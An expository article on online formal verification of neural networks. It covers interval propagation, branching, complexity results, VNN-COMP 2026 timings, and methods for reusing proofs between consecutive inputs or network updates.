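# Online verification of neural networks: reusing results between consecutive inputs

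## What verifying a neural network means, and what it costs

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. Testing checks only some of those inputs. Engineers normally verify a network once, before they deploy it, which is called offline verification. Online verification repeats the proof while the system runs. Each proof covers only the inputs the system faces at that moment, and reuses results from a moment earlier to save work. Online verification is of most interest for robots, vehicles and video systems, where nobody can list all future inputs but each input resembles the one before. The main obstacle is speed, because a controller may have to act several times a second and a single proof can take seconds or minutes.

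### Networks and specifications

A feedforward network is a stack of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input x by A, adds b, and applies the activation function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), applied separately to each number in the result, and each number belongs to one neuron. A neuron is active if it receives a value of zero or more, which it outputs unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network reduces to one linear function (plus a constant), which makes exact reasoning about ReLU networks possible.

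Bollig compares two tiny networks that illustrate why testing falls short. Both have two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The first uses only the weights 1, 0 and −1 and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, as a trained network would. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it seems to compute the maximum with a small error. But for (100, 0) its weights give about 107.9, which is 7.9 too high. No number of such samples can establish that the error stays below 10 for all inputs between 0 and 100, but a verifier, a program that searches for proofs of such claims, can.

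Stating such a requirement takes a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. The specification is that every input in X gives an output in Y, written f(X) ⊆ Y. The reachable set f(X) contains every output the network can produce from inputs in X. Linear inequalities usually describe both X and Y.

Local robustness is a common specification for classifiers, which have one output per class and pick the class with the largest output. For an image that the network assigns to class c and a small distance ε, X contains every image within ε of the original in the maximum norm, meaning that no pixel value changes by more than ε. Y contains every output vector in which c has the largest entry. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of test problems with images of 3,072 numbers and ε = 1/255,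 one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Even with this small ε, X contains up to 3^3072 different digital images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

A proof of local robustness does not show that c is the right class. Bollig points out that it is extraordinarily hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a network.

### Interval propagation

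The reachable set of a large network is hard to compute exactly, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation lies inside Y, the specification holds.

Interval propagation is the simplest way to get one. It tracks a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and carries them through the network layer by layer. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, illustrate it with a network small enough to work by hand:

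f(x) = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x), with inputs X = [−5, 3] and allowed outputs Y = [−2, 12].

The first neuron receives −2x, which lies in [−6, 10], so its output lies in [0, 10]. The second receives x, which lies in [−5, 3], so its output lies in [0, 3]. Adding the lower bounds and then the upper bounds gives [0, 13]. Since 13 is more than 12, these bounds don't prove the property.

The specification still holds. The function equals −2x for negative x and x for positive x, so the reachable set is [0, 10], which lies inside Y. An output of 13 would need x = −5 in the first neuron and x = 3 in the second at the same time. The error arises because intervals don't record that both neurons receive the same x.

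Wei and Liu remove the error by cutting the input set into two pieces, called branches:

- On [−5, −1] the first neuron receives a value in [2, 10] and the second a value in [−5, −1]. The second neuron is inactive throughout and outputs 0. The sum is [2, 10].
- On [−1, 3] the first neuron receives a value in [−6, 2] and outputs [0, 2], while the second outputs [0, 3]. The sum is [0, 5].

Both results lie inside [−2, 12] and the two branches together cover X, so the specification holds. The bounds on the first branch are exact because neither neuron switches between active and inactive there. The bounds on the second branch are still wider than the true output range of [0, 3], but they are tight enough to prove the specification.

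### Soundness, completeness and branching

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. Interval propagation is sound because its bounds always contain the reachable set. SobolBox, a VNN-COMP 2026 entrant, is unsound. It evaluates the network at many sample points, searches for the extreme outputs, and reports that the specification holds if the extremes it found are allowed. Its bounds can be too narrow, so its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

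A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or finds an input that violates it. Interval propagation alone is not complete, as the result [0, 13] shows. The standard remedy is branching. The basic algorithm in Wei and Liu starts with a list that contains only X. It takes a branch off the list and checks whether an over-approximation of the branch's outputs lies within Y. If it does, the algorithm marks the branch as safe. If the algorithm finds a violation, it stops. If it can establish neither safety nor a violation, it splits the branch in two and adds both halves to the end of the list. The specification holds if the list becomes empty.

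The example splits the input range. A verifier can also split on whether a particular neuron is active, and Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe the search tree that results. Each node of the tree fixes some neurons as active or inactive, and each split fixes one more. The two neurons of the running example allow four combinations:

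| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | −5 ≤ x < 0 | −2x, at most 10 |
| inactive | active | 0 < x ≤ 3 | x, at most 3 |
| active | active | x = 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | none | none |

The two neurons cannot both be inactive, because x would have to be positive and negative at once. A verifier that detects this drops the combination without further work.

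Splitting on neurons gives completeness because a network has finitely many neurons, and fixing them all leaves a linear function, which standard methods can check exactly. Splitting the input range can go on forever if intervals are the only bounds. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, so it satisfies a property that allows only 0 as the output. But on a branch where x ranges from a to b, with 0 < a < b, intervals give the bounds [a − b, b − a], which include values other than 0 however close a and b are.

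Splitting inputs is simple and works well when there are few of them. Halving every input range once produces 32 branches for a network with five inputs, but 2^3072 for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. PyRAT, another of the competition's tools, can split inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

A verifier with better bounds needs fewer branches. The leading tools propagate linear functions of the input instead of two numbers per neuron, which preserves part of the connection that intervals lose. In the example, the first neuron receives a value z between −6 and 10. Over that range, ReLU(z) is at most 0.625(z + 6), and substituting z = −2x gives 3.75 − 1.25x. Similarly, the second neuron is at most 0.375x + 1.875. The sum of the two lines is 5.625 − 0.875x, which is at most 10 on [−5, 3]. Neither neuron can go below 0, so the output lies in [0, 10], which is the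 exact reachable set, found without splitting. In deep networks, the gaps between the lines and the true ReLU functions add up from layer to layer, and the verifier still has to split.

Splitting accounts for most of the running time. A single interval pass takes about as much computation as running the network a couple of times, but the number of passes can double with each level of splits. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has 2^300 combinations of active and inactive neurons, about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds eliminate nearly all of them early, but many branches can still remain. When Wei and Liu measured their own verifier, the reachable-set computations caused by splitting took up to 99.4% of the running time. A method that aims to save time from one proof to the next therefore has to reduce the number of branches or the work per branch.

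### Why no verifier is fast on every network

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete when the problem is to decide whether some input in X has a bad output. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it. To show that finding an input with a bad output is hard, they translated 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment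 of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

The translation gives each variable one network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If the three terms of a clause have the values q1, q2 and q3, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3). This is 0 if all three terms are false and 1 if one is true. It is still 1 if two or three are true, because ReLU turns negative values into 0. The network then adds the results for all clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the assignment satisfies every clause. Extra ReLU neurons exclude inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the network can reach this total could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

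Deciding whether *all* inputs are safe is the same problem as deciding whether any input is unsafe, with yes and no swapped, and it is coNP-complete. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves coNP-completeness for robustness in the maximum norm.

Verification is mostly still hard for small or simple networks. According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with many layers but very few neurons in each. With one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, finding a violation is NP-complete. With one neuron per layer it takes polynomial time, and the cases of two and three are open.

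All these results concern the worst case, and they poorly predict how hard a particular network is to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, converted into networks much as in the 2017 proof, and four tools solved all of them. But unless fast methods exist for all of NP, no tool can guarantee an answer within a reasonable time for every network. This is a nuisance when engineers run a proof once before deployment, and a more serious problem when a system needs an answer at every step.

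### Offline verification in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its seventh edition, whose results were presented in July 2026, is a good measure of what offline verification can do. Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark also chooses its time limits, which may add up to at most six hours, although two benchmarks in the published list exceed this, at 11.5 and 15 hours. The main track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks.

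A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A counterexample is an input that violates the specification, with a small numerical tolerance on the output. A timeout scores zero, and there is no bonus for speed. Teams therefore have good reason to tune their tools to solve as many instances as possible within the time limit, rather than to solve easy instances faster. A tool tuned for quick answers might well be faster than the times below.

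α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branching on graphics processors, won with 2,344.0 points out of a possible 2,400. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, ahead of PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5). Vibecheck was new: a team at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

To compare the times with what a running system needs, we assume a controller that acts every 0.1 s. This round figure does not come from the competition. ACAS Xu is the classic benchmark for small control networks. Its 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. For image classifiers, the CIFAR100 benchmark has two networks with 17 and 19 convolutional layers.

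| | ACAS Xu | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 3,072 |
| Time limit per instance | 116 s | 100 s |
| The limit in periods of 0.1 s | 1,160 | 1,000 |
| Instances that α,β-CROWN solved | 186 of 186 | 160 of 200 |
| Time of its proofs | 0.26 s to over 12 s | 2.4 s to over 30 s |
| Its proofs in periods of 0.1 s | about 3 to over 120 | 24 to over 300 |

Some ACAS Xu proofs fit into a single period. The tool nnenum finished several of them in 0.01 to 0.09 s, but it needed more than a minute on other ACAS Xu instances, including one that took nnenum 77.5 s and PyRAT 1.93 s. For a controller with a deadline, this spread would be a bigger problem than the average. The tools also ran on powerful hardware, with 64 virtual processors for nnenum and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory for α,β-CROWN. The times exclude start-up, which took 0.9 s for nnenum and 5.6 s for α,β-CROWN, although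 a verifier that stays loaded would start up only once.

Verification may be faster online than the table suggests. The CIFAR100 benchmark excludes every image that a simple bounding method could verify, so the remaining images are harder than a typical one. The ACAS Xu specifications cover whole regions of possible flight situations, whereas an online check would cover only situations close to the current one, and a smaller input set generally needs fewer branches. These differences could account for much of the gap on ACAS Xu, but I don't expect them to close it for image classifiers, where the fastest α,β-CROWN proof takes 24 periods.

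None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a sequence of related queries with a deadline for each. Several come from running systems, such as video streaming, aircraft taxiing and the control of small robots, but each instance is separate and has its own time limit. Even the CORA benchmark, which its proposers designed to reward fast verification, allows about 30 s per instance, or 300 periods. The organisers have not yet published descriptions of some benchmarks, including one on adaptive cruise control, but its time budget also works out at about 100 s per instance. They list a "batch-processing mode" only as an idea for future competitions.

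Elsaleh and colleagues observe that users often run long series of closely related queries about one network, for example to find the largest ε for which a classification is robust. Current verifiers nevertheless start each query from scratch and discard what they derived in the previous query.

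## Carrying a proof over to a larger input range (2020)

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) works out when much of an old proof can be reused after the set of inputs grows. The problem arises in developing self-driving cars. Engineers prove that a car's network f meets its specification on a range of inputs X, meaning that its outputs stay within an allowed set Y. When the car drives, some of the network's inputs fall just outside X. The network may well handle these correctly too, but the proof doesn't cover them. If Δ is the set of new inputs, the engineers now need to prove that f(X ∪ Δ) ⊆ Y.

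Even though X is already verified, verifying Δ alone can take a lot of work, because Δ is usually a thin shell around X and verifiers work best on boxes, meaning sets with one interval per input. If the range has grown on every side, the smallest box around the shell is the whole enlarged range. Cutting the shell into boxes can take two per input, and each box needs its own pass through the whole network. Cheng and Yan instead save work by redoing only the early layers and keeping the old proof for the rest.

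### The proof as a chain of sets

Suppose the network has n layers g1, ..., gn. The stored proof consists of sets S1, ..., Sn, one per layer, that satisfy three conditions:

- For every x in X, g1(x) lies in S1.
- For every s in Si, g(i+1)(s) lies in S(i+1).
- Sn lies inside Y.

Interval propagation produces such a chain as a by-product. Each Si is the box of bounds on the neurons of layer i, so storing it takes two numbers per neuron.

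By Cheng and Yan's Proposition 1, if the first two layers map every x in X ∪ Δ into S2, meaning g2(g1(x)) ∈ S2, then f(X ∪ Δ) ⊆ Y. Proposition 2 extends this check to later layers. The verifier computes new sets S1′, ..., Sj′ for the enlarged range, and if layer j + 1 maps Sj′ into the old set S(j+1), the specification holds for all of X ∪ Δ.

The proof is the same in both cases. Take any x in X ∪ Δ, and let k be the layer where the match occurs. The network's value after layer k is some s in Sk. By the second condition, layer k + 1 sends s into S(k+1), the next layer sends the result into S(k+2), and so on up to Sn, which lies inside Y. So f(x) is in Y.

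Only the first condition involves X. The later ones hold for every point in the stored sets, including points that no input in X can produce. These extra points are normally a drawback, but here the values produced by the new inputs can fall among them.

### A worked example

In Cheng and Yan's example, the old proof bounds a neuron in the second layer by 12. Interval arithmetic on the enlarged input range gives a bound of 12.4, which is too large. An exact check of the first two layers gives 6.2, so the old proof still holds for the later layers.

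A network small enough to check by hand gives the same three numbers. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and the neurons

n1 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2), n2 = ReLU(x2 − 2·x1), m = ReLU(2·n1 + 2·n2).

When both inputs are between −1 and 1, n1 and n2 are each at most 3, so interval arithmetic gives m an upper bound of 2·3 + 2·3 = 12. If both inputs can go up to 1.1, the bounds on n1 and n2 rise to 3.1, and the bound on m rises to 12.4.

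For the exact maximum, note that 2·n1 + 2·n2 is a convex function of the inputs, since each ReLU bends upwards and both weights are positive. A convex function on a box takes its largest value at a corner, so four evaluations are enough:

| x1 | x2 | n1 | n2 | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 1.1 | −1 | 3.1 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neurons n1 and n2 never reach 3.1 at the same time, but interval bounds don't capture this. On the old range, the true maximum of m was 6, half the stored bound of 12. The upper limit of both inputs could rise to 4 before m exceeded 12.

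The example also shows why the match has to come after the first layer. Interval bounds on a single layer are exact for each neuron, so S1 has no room to spare, and n1 leaves its old bound of 3 at once. More generally, repeating the same interval calculation on a larger range can never give narrower bounds than before. A match therefore needs either a tighter method for the new check or stored sets that someone made wider than necessary. (It can also happen that the enlargement has no effect on the bounds at some layer, for instance because the affected neurons stay inactive.)

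An exact check is feasible because it covers only part of the network. If a network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons, the first two layers have at most 2^100 combinations of active and inactive neurons, compared with 2^300 for all six.

### The experiment with a model car

Cheng and Yan tested the method on a 1/10-scale car with a camera and a graphics processor. The car's network takes a 224 × 224-pixel colour image and returns a number v between 0 and 1. The car multiplies v by 224 to get the horizontal position of the next point to steer towards, at a fixed height in the image. They trained the network on a standard image collection, replaced its last layer, and trained it again on hand-labelled pictures from their race track.

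Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after the convolutions, mainly because the tools of the time couldn't handle more. The input of the proof is therefore the list of values that the convolutional layers pass on, rather than an image. They recorded the minimum and maximum of each value over the whole data set, added a buffer, and used the resulting box as X. They then let the car drive around the track. Whenever an image produced a value outside the box, they recorded the wider bound, and the wider bounds together gave X ∪ Δ.

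This way of choosing X comes from earlier work on full-size cars. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that computes a waypoint from a camera image. They explain that if a proof has to cover every possible combination of pixel values, the verifier always finds counterexamples, but these are images without texture or otherwise unlike anything a camera would record. Restricting the late layers to values seen in the data removes such cases. With this restriction, they could prove that when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left, but they couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight. Separate intervals for each neuron were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.

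However, the proof covers an image only if all the recorded neurons stay inside their ranges, so a program on the car, called a runtime monitor, has to check this for each image. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a check that compares each neuron's value with the recorded minimum minus a small buffer and the recorded maximum plus the same buffer. When a value falls outside these limits, the monitor can raise a warning, but at that moment nobody knows whether the output is safe.

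Cheng and Yan re-verified the network with ReluVal, a verifier that propagates linear functions of the input together with intervals. They cut the network into two parts. If the first part still mapped the enlarged range into the stored set, they stopped there. They also fine-tuned the network four times in a row and measured how long it took to verify each new version with the stored sets. They left the convolutions unchanged so that all versions shared the same input range. All the specifications still held. The table gives each re-verification time as a share of the original proof time.

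| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger input range | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Fine-tuned network | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

For a larger input range, reuse was between 19 and 625 times as fast as the original proof. The figures for the fine-tuned networks count only the slowest of several checks that can run in parallel, so they would be worse on a single processor. Cheng and Yan attribute the 37.52% figure to the original proof already being quick, which left little time to save.

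Four successful cases on one small car are too few to establish a general speed-up or to estimate how often a match fails elsewhere. The buffers probably helped too, since a proof on a deliberately widened box has wider stored sets. Still, when the input range grew, reuse cut the time by more than 94% in every case, which is far too much to be noise.

### When the network changes, or no set matches

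Fine-tuning changes the layers, so the verifier has to recheck all of them. It must show that the new first layer maps X ∪ Δ into S1, that each later layer maps its old set into the next one, and that the last layer maps its old set into Y. These are n separate one-layer problems that can run in parallel. The verifier may also keep only some of the sets. With six layers and only S2 and S4 kept, there are three checks of two layers each. Checks that span more layers take more computation but are more likely to succeed, because the verifier can track how neurons depend on each other across those layers.

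If one link fails, Cheng and Yan suggest a local repair in which the verifier replaces the set that was too small with a larger one and propagates the larger set layer by layer. Once the result lies inside a later stored set, the rest of the old proof applies.

If no later set contains the new set, the verifier can check whether any real input reaches the part outside the old sets. If none does, the excess comes only from loose bounds, and the old sets still contain every value that can occur. Cheng and Yan also give a condition that compares the growth of the input range with the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. In the worst case, containment already fails at the first set, and the whole network needs a new proof.

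All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a failed match leaves open whether the network is safe, and the time spent on the attempt is lost. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that a related method, which builds stored sets to match many inputs, sometimes made verification slower than it was without reuse.

### Why a solver's cuts don't carry over

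The chain of sets suits verifiers that work layer by layer. Many exact verifiers instead translate the whole problem into a mixed-integer program, a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, give the usual encoding of a ReLU neuron. Let t be the value it receives and y its output, and let z be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Then

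y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ t − l·(1 − z),

where l and u are bounds on t over the input set. For n1 in the example above, the old range gives u = 3. On the enlarged range n1 can reach 3.1, and the old inequality y ≤ 3z would forbid this.

That mistake is easy to avoid by computing u again. Cuts are more of a problem. A cut is an extra inequality that the solver adds to tighten its bounds, and it is valid if it excludes no solution in which every z is really 0 or 1. A formula in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) yields this cut for n1 on the old range:

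n1 ≤ 2 − 2·x2 − z.

The cut is valid there. If the neuron is active, the cut becomes x1 − 2·x2 ≤ 1 − 2·x2, which holds because x1 is at most 1. If the neuron is inactive, the cut becomes 0 ≤ 2 − 2·x2, which holds because x2 is at most 1. But at the new input (1.1, −1), n1 is 3.1 and the right-hand side is 3, so the cut excludes an input that can occur.

Suppose the specification is n1 ≤ 3.05. This is false on the enlarged range, with (1.1, −1) as a counterexample. A solver that reused the old cut without checking it would be unsound, because it would conclude that n1 is at most 3 and report the specification as proved.

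Cheng and Yan noticed that cuts can become invalid when the input set grows, and left open how to build reuse into exact solvers. Cuts stay valid when the set shrinks, because a cut that excludes no solution on the larger set excludes none on the smaller one. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that when the set grows, the solver may also have to reopen branches that it had ruled out.

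Bosman and colleagues restarted a solver with its earlier search tree and cuts, which reduced the average time for robustness proofs on a small digit classifier from 538 s to 16 s. Only the radius ε differed between the old and new problems. They used SYMPHONY, a general-purpose solver that lacks the special techniques of modern verifiers, so a better tool may avoid much of the 538 s even without the restart. A controller that acts every 0.1 s would still act 160 times during a 16 s proof.

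### Re-verification between engineering rounds

Cheng and Yan didn't need to meet any such period, because they produced the new proof after the car had driven and they had collected the out-of-range values. Their method belongs to a development cycle in which engineers deploy a network, gather data, perhaps retrain, and verify again before the next release. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the aim of FOCETA, a European research project, in similar terms, as a "continuous loop of improvement between development and operation". *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) groups Cheng and Yan with methods for re-verifying a network after further training.

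The results are given as percentages of the original proof time, not in seconds, so they don't show whether the method would be fast enough to run at every input. A new proof that takes 0.16% of the original time would fit into 0.1 s if the original took about a minute, but at 5.27% the original would have to take less than 2 s.

The logic would, however, work just as well at every input, because the proof of the two propositions does not require the enlarged range to contain the old one. The same argument covers an input set that has moved entirely away from X, provided its values lie inside a stored set at some layer.

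## Verification at every time step: the problem set out in 2021

Wei and Liu, unlike Cheng and Yan, consider systems that need a proof at every time step, before they use the network's output. In a paper first posted in June 2021, they give two reasons why one proof before deployment may not be enough. A video camera keeps delivering new images, which engineers can't list in advance. Some robots also adapt their networks after deployment, so the network in use is no longer the one that the engineers verified.

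Researchers on automated driving had already made the first argument about planned manoeuvres. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, verify safety during the drive because every traffic situation is unique. Their method computes all the positions that the automated vehicle could occupy and all those that other road users could occupy, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances, and checks that the two sets never overlap. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, add that grouping similar situations would still leave too many to verify in practice. Both methods check a vehicle's motion against a model of the traffic, whereas Wei and Liu want a proof about a neural network's output.

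### The offline and online requirements

Let X(t) be the set of inputs that the network may receive at time step t, and Y(t) the set of outputs allowed at that step. Wei and Liu write the offline requirement as

f(X(1) ∪ X(2) ∪ ...) ⊆ Y(1) ∩ Y(2) ∩ ...

In words, every input that could occur at any step must give an output that is allowed at all steps. The online requirement is

f_t(X(t)) ⊆ Y(t) at each step t,

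where f_t is the network as it stands at that step. If the network never changes, the offline requirement implies the online one, but the converse is false. Take the running example, f(x) = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x), with X(1) = [−5, −4], Y(1) = [8, 10], X(2) = [2, 3] and Y(2) = [2, 3]. The network meets the online requirement at both steps. It can't meet the offline one, because no output lies in both [8, 10] and [2, 3].

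This comparison is a little unfair to offline verification. Engineers can prove a list of separate specifications, each with its own input region and output limits, and such a list would easily handle the example. The difficulty is that someone has to write the list before deployment, and its regions have to cover every input the system will receive.

An online system needs a proof because its sensors are noisy. If it knew its input exactly, it could just run the network and check the output. To account for the noise, X(t) usually contains the measured input and everything within some distance of it, and the proof shows that the output would be acceptable for all of these. For a classifier, the specification is local robustness around the measured image.

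The number of inputs strongly affects how much smaller the online problem is than the offline one. Suppose a controller has five inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its sensors are accurate to within 0.01. Then X(t) is a box 0.02 wide in each direction, and it takes 50^5, or 312.5 million, of these boxes to fill the input space. A controller that acts every 0.1 s takes about a year to run that many steps. An offline verifier would probably need far fewer proofs, because it can often prove a large region at once, so offline verification may well be the better choice for a fixed controller of this size. For an image network with 3,072 inputs, the input space contains 50^3072 boxes, and a proof for all possible images is infeasible. Online verification would therefore be most useful for image networks, but it is also hardest to achieve there because verifiers are slowest on them.

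Online verification is a smaller problem, but each proof covers only the current step. A car's network may give an acceptable output now, and a moment later the car may be too close to an obstacle to brake. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) partly address this by verifying a region ahead of the system's current state, which gives a guarantee for a limited period into the future. They check a neural certificate, a network whose values serve as evidence that the system stays safe.

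Waiting for the proof also delays every output. If the proof takes 0.05 s, a car at 30 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time. The proof can fail, either because the network violates the specification or because the verifier runs out of time. When an offline proof fails, engineers can fix the network before anyone relies on it, but an online proof fails while the system is operating. Wei and Liu propose stopping the system and repairing the network. That may suit a robot arm, but stopping a moving vehicle can be dangerous, so later methods keep a fallback ready.

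A mixed design avoids some of these problems. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot whose developers run a computationally intensive verifier once, before deployment, to divide the possible inputs into a certified region and an uncertified one. While the robot runs, a lightweight program checks which region the current input is in. In the certified region, the robot carries out the network's action directly. In the uncertified region, a safety program called a shield replaces the action if it is unsafe. This design works well if the certified region is large and the network stays fixed. If the network's weights changed, the developers would have to verify it again because the certified region would no longer be valid.

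### How far one input set is from the next

Repeating a full proof at every step would be too slow for most networks, so Wei and Liu look for a way to use the similarity between steps. They call this similarity temporal dependency, which is a bound on how much the verification problem changes from one step to the next. The change may be in the input set, the network's weights or the output limits.

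For the input set, they measure the distance from the new set X(t) to the old set X(t0), where t0 is the reference step, the earlier step whose result the verifier wants to reuse:

d(X(t), X(t0)) = the maximum, over all x in X(t), of the distance from x to the nearest point of X(t0).

In the running example, let X(t0) = [−5, 3] and X(t) = [−6, 3]. Every point from −5 to 3 is also in X(t0), so its distance to X(t0) is 0. The point of X(t) farthest from X(t0) is −6, and its nearest point in X(t0) is −5, so the distance between the two sets is 1.

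For the method to be sound, the distance must be measured from the new set to the old one, although Wei and Liu's notation isn't consistent about the order. This distance is 0 when the new set lies inside the old one, which is exactly when the old proof covers all of the new set. Measured from old to new, the distance here would be 0 because [−6, 3] contains all of [−5, 3], and a verifier would treat the set as unchanged even though the old proof doesn't cover −6.

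Sometimes a bound on the change in input is known before the next input arrives. If a robot moves at no more than 2 m/s and measures its position every 0.1 s, it moves at most 0.2 m per step. After five steps, it is at most 1 m from where it started. A proof that covers every position within 1 m of the starting point therefore remains valid for at least five steps, provided the other inputs and the network stay the same.

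A small distance between consecutive inputs is a much safer assumption for positions and speeds than for raw video images. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and X(t) contains all images within ε of the current frame in the maximum norm. The distance between two such sets is then the largest change in any single pixel value. If the whole scene gets brighter by 1/255, the distance is only 1/255. But if a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, some pixels change by almost the whole scale, and the distance is close to 1 even though the two frames look nearly identical to a person.

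For a changing network, the corresponding bound limits the change in each weight. If the running example's first weight changes from −2 to −2.1, the output at x = −5 rises from 10 to 10.5. A weight change can affect the outputs on every branch, whereas a change in the input set may leave many branches unaffected.

### The general loop

A verifier that has finished the proof at step t0 holds a list of branches that it proved safe. At step t it starts from this list instead of from the whole input set:

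1. It adjusts the old branches so that together they cover X(t).
2. If a branch is unchanged or has become smaller, it keeps the old result.
3. If a branch has grown or moved, it compares the distance with the branch's margin, the amount of change that the earlier proof is known to tolerate. If the distance is within the margin, it keeps the old result.
4. Otherwise it computes the branch's reachable set again, and splits the branch further if the bounds are too loose.

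If every branch is safe, the system can use the network's output. If the verifier finds a violation, it stops. This version of the loop assumes that the network and the output limits stay the same. If the network changes or the output limits become tighter, even an unchanged branch needs a margin test or a new computation.

In the running example, the old branches are [−5, −1] and [−1, 3], and the allowed outputs are [−2, 12]. When the input set becomes [−6, 3], the verifier extends the first branch to [−6, −1] and leaves the second unchanged, so the second result carries over immediately. On the first branch, the old output bounds were [2, 10], so the output could rise by 2 without exceeding the upper limit. Since this network's output changes by at most 2 when x changes by 1, the margin is 1. The distance is also 1, so the first result carries over too. The highest output is now 12, which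 is exactly the upper limit.

The verifier has proved the specification for [−6, 3] with no new interval passes. Without a margin test, it would need one pass, for the branch that grew. Starting from scratch would take three passes, because the first, over all of [−6, 3], gives bounds of [0, 15] and fails, and each half then needs its own pass.

Suppose the input set grows again, to [−7, 3]. The distance from the reference branch [−5, −1] to [−7, −1] is 2, which exceeds the margin. The verifier recomputes the branch and gets [2, 14]. Splitting won't help, because the network returns 14 at x = −7. The specification is false at this step, so the system must not use the output.

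Each step moved the edge of the input set by only 1, and the margin was 1. A verifier that compared each set with the one immediately before it and kept using the original margin would therefore accept every step, however far the input drifted. After reusing a result, the verifier must instead keep measuring from the set for which it computed the bounds, or subtract the distance already used from the margin. It gets a new reference step with a full margin only when it computes the bounds again.

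### Reusing a search and reusing a verdict

The loop reuses both the search, meaning the choice of branches, and the verdict that a particular branch is safe.

Reusing the search can't make the verifier unsound, as long as the branches cover the whole input set and the verifier checks each one again. A bad cut only makes it slower. If the verifier reused a cut at 2.9 instead of −1, interval bounds on [−6, 2.9] would give [0, 14.9] and fail. The verifier would then have to split that branch, finishing after four passes instead of the three it needs from scratch. A good cut saves work because the verifier skips the failed attempts that led to it. Since splitting takes nearly all the time in Wei and Liu's verifier, this saving can be large even if no verdict can be reused.

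Reusing a verdict saves more computation because the verifier doesn't have to compute the branch at all, but it requires a proof that the verdict still applies. Without that proof, a verifier that reused the verdict on [−5, −1] for [−7, −1] would report a false specification as proved. It would find the violation at −7 if it reused only the branch and checked it again.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that reuses a verifier's search. The method runs a long series of verification queries to find which input features a classification depends on, and successive queries usually differ by one or a few features. The verifier saves the subproblems at the ends of its search tree and starts the next search from them.

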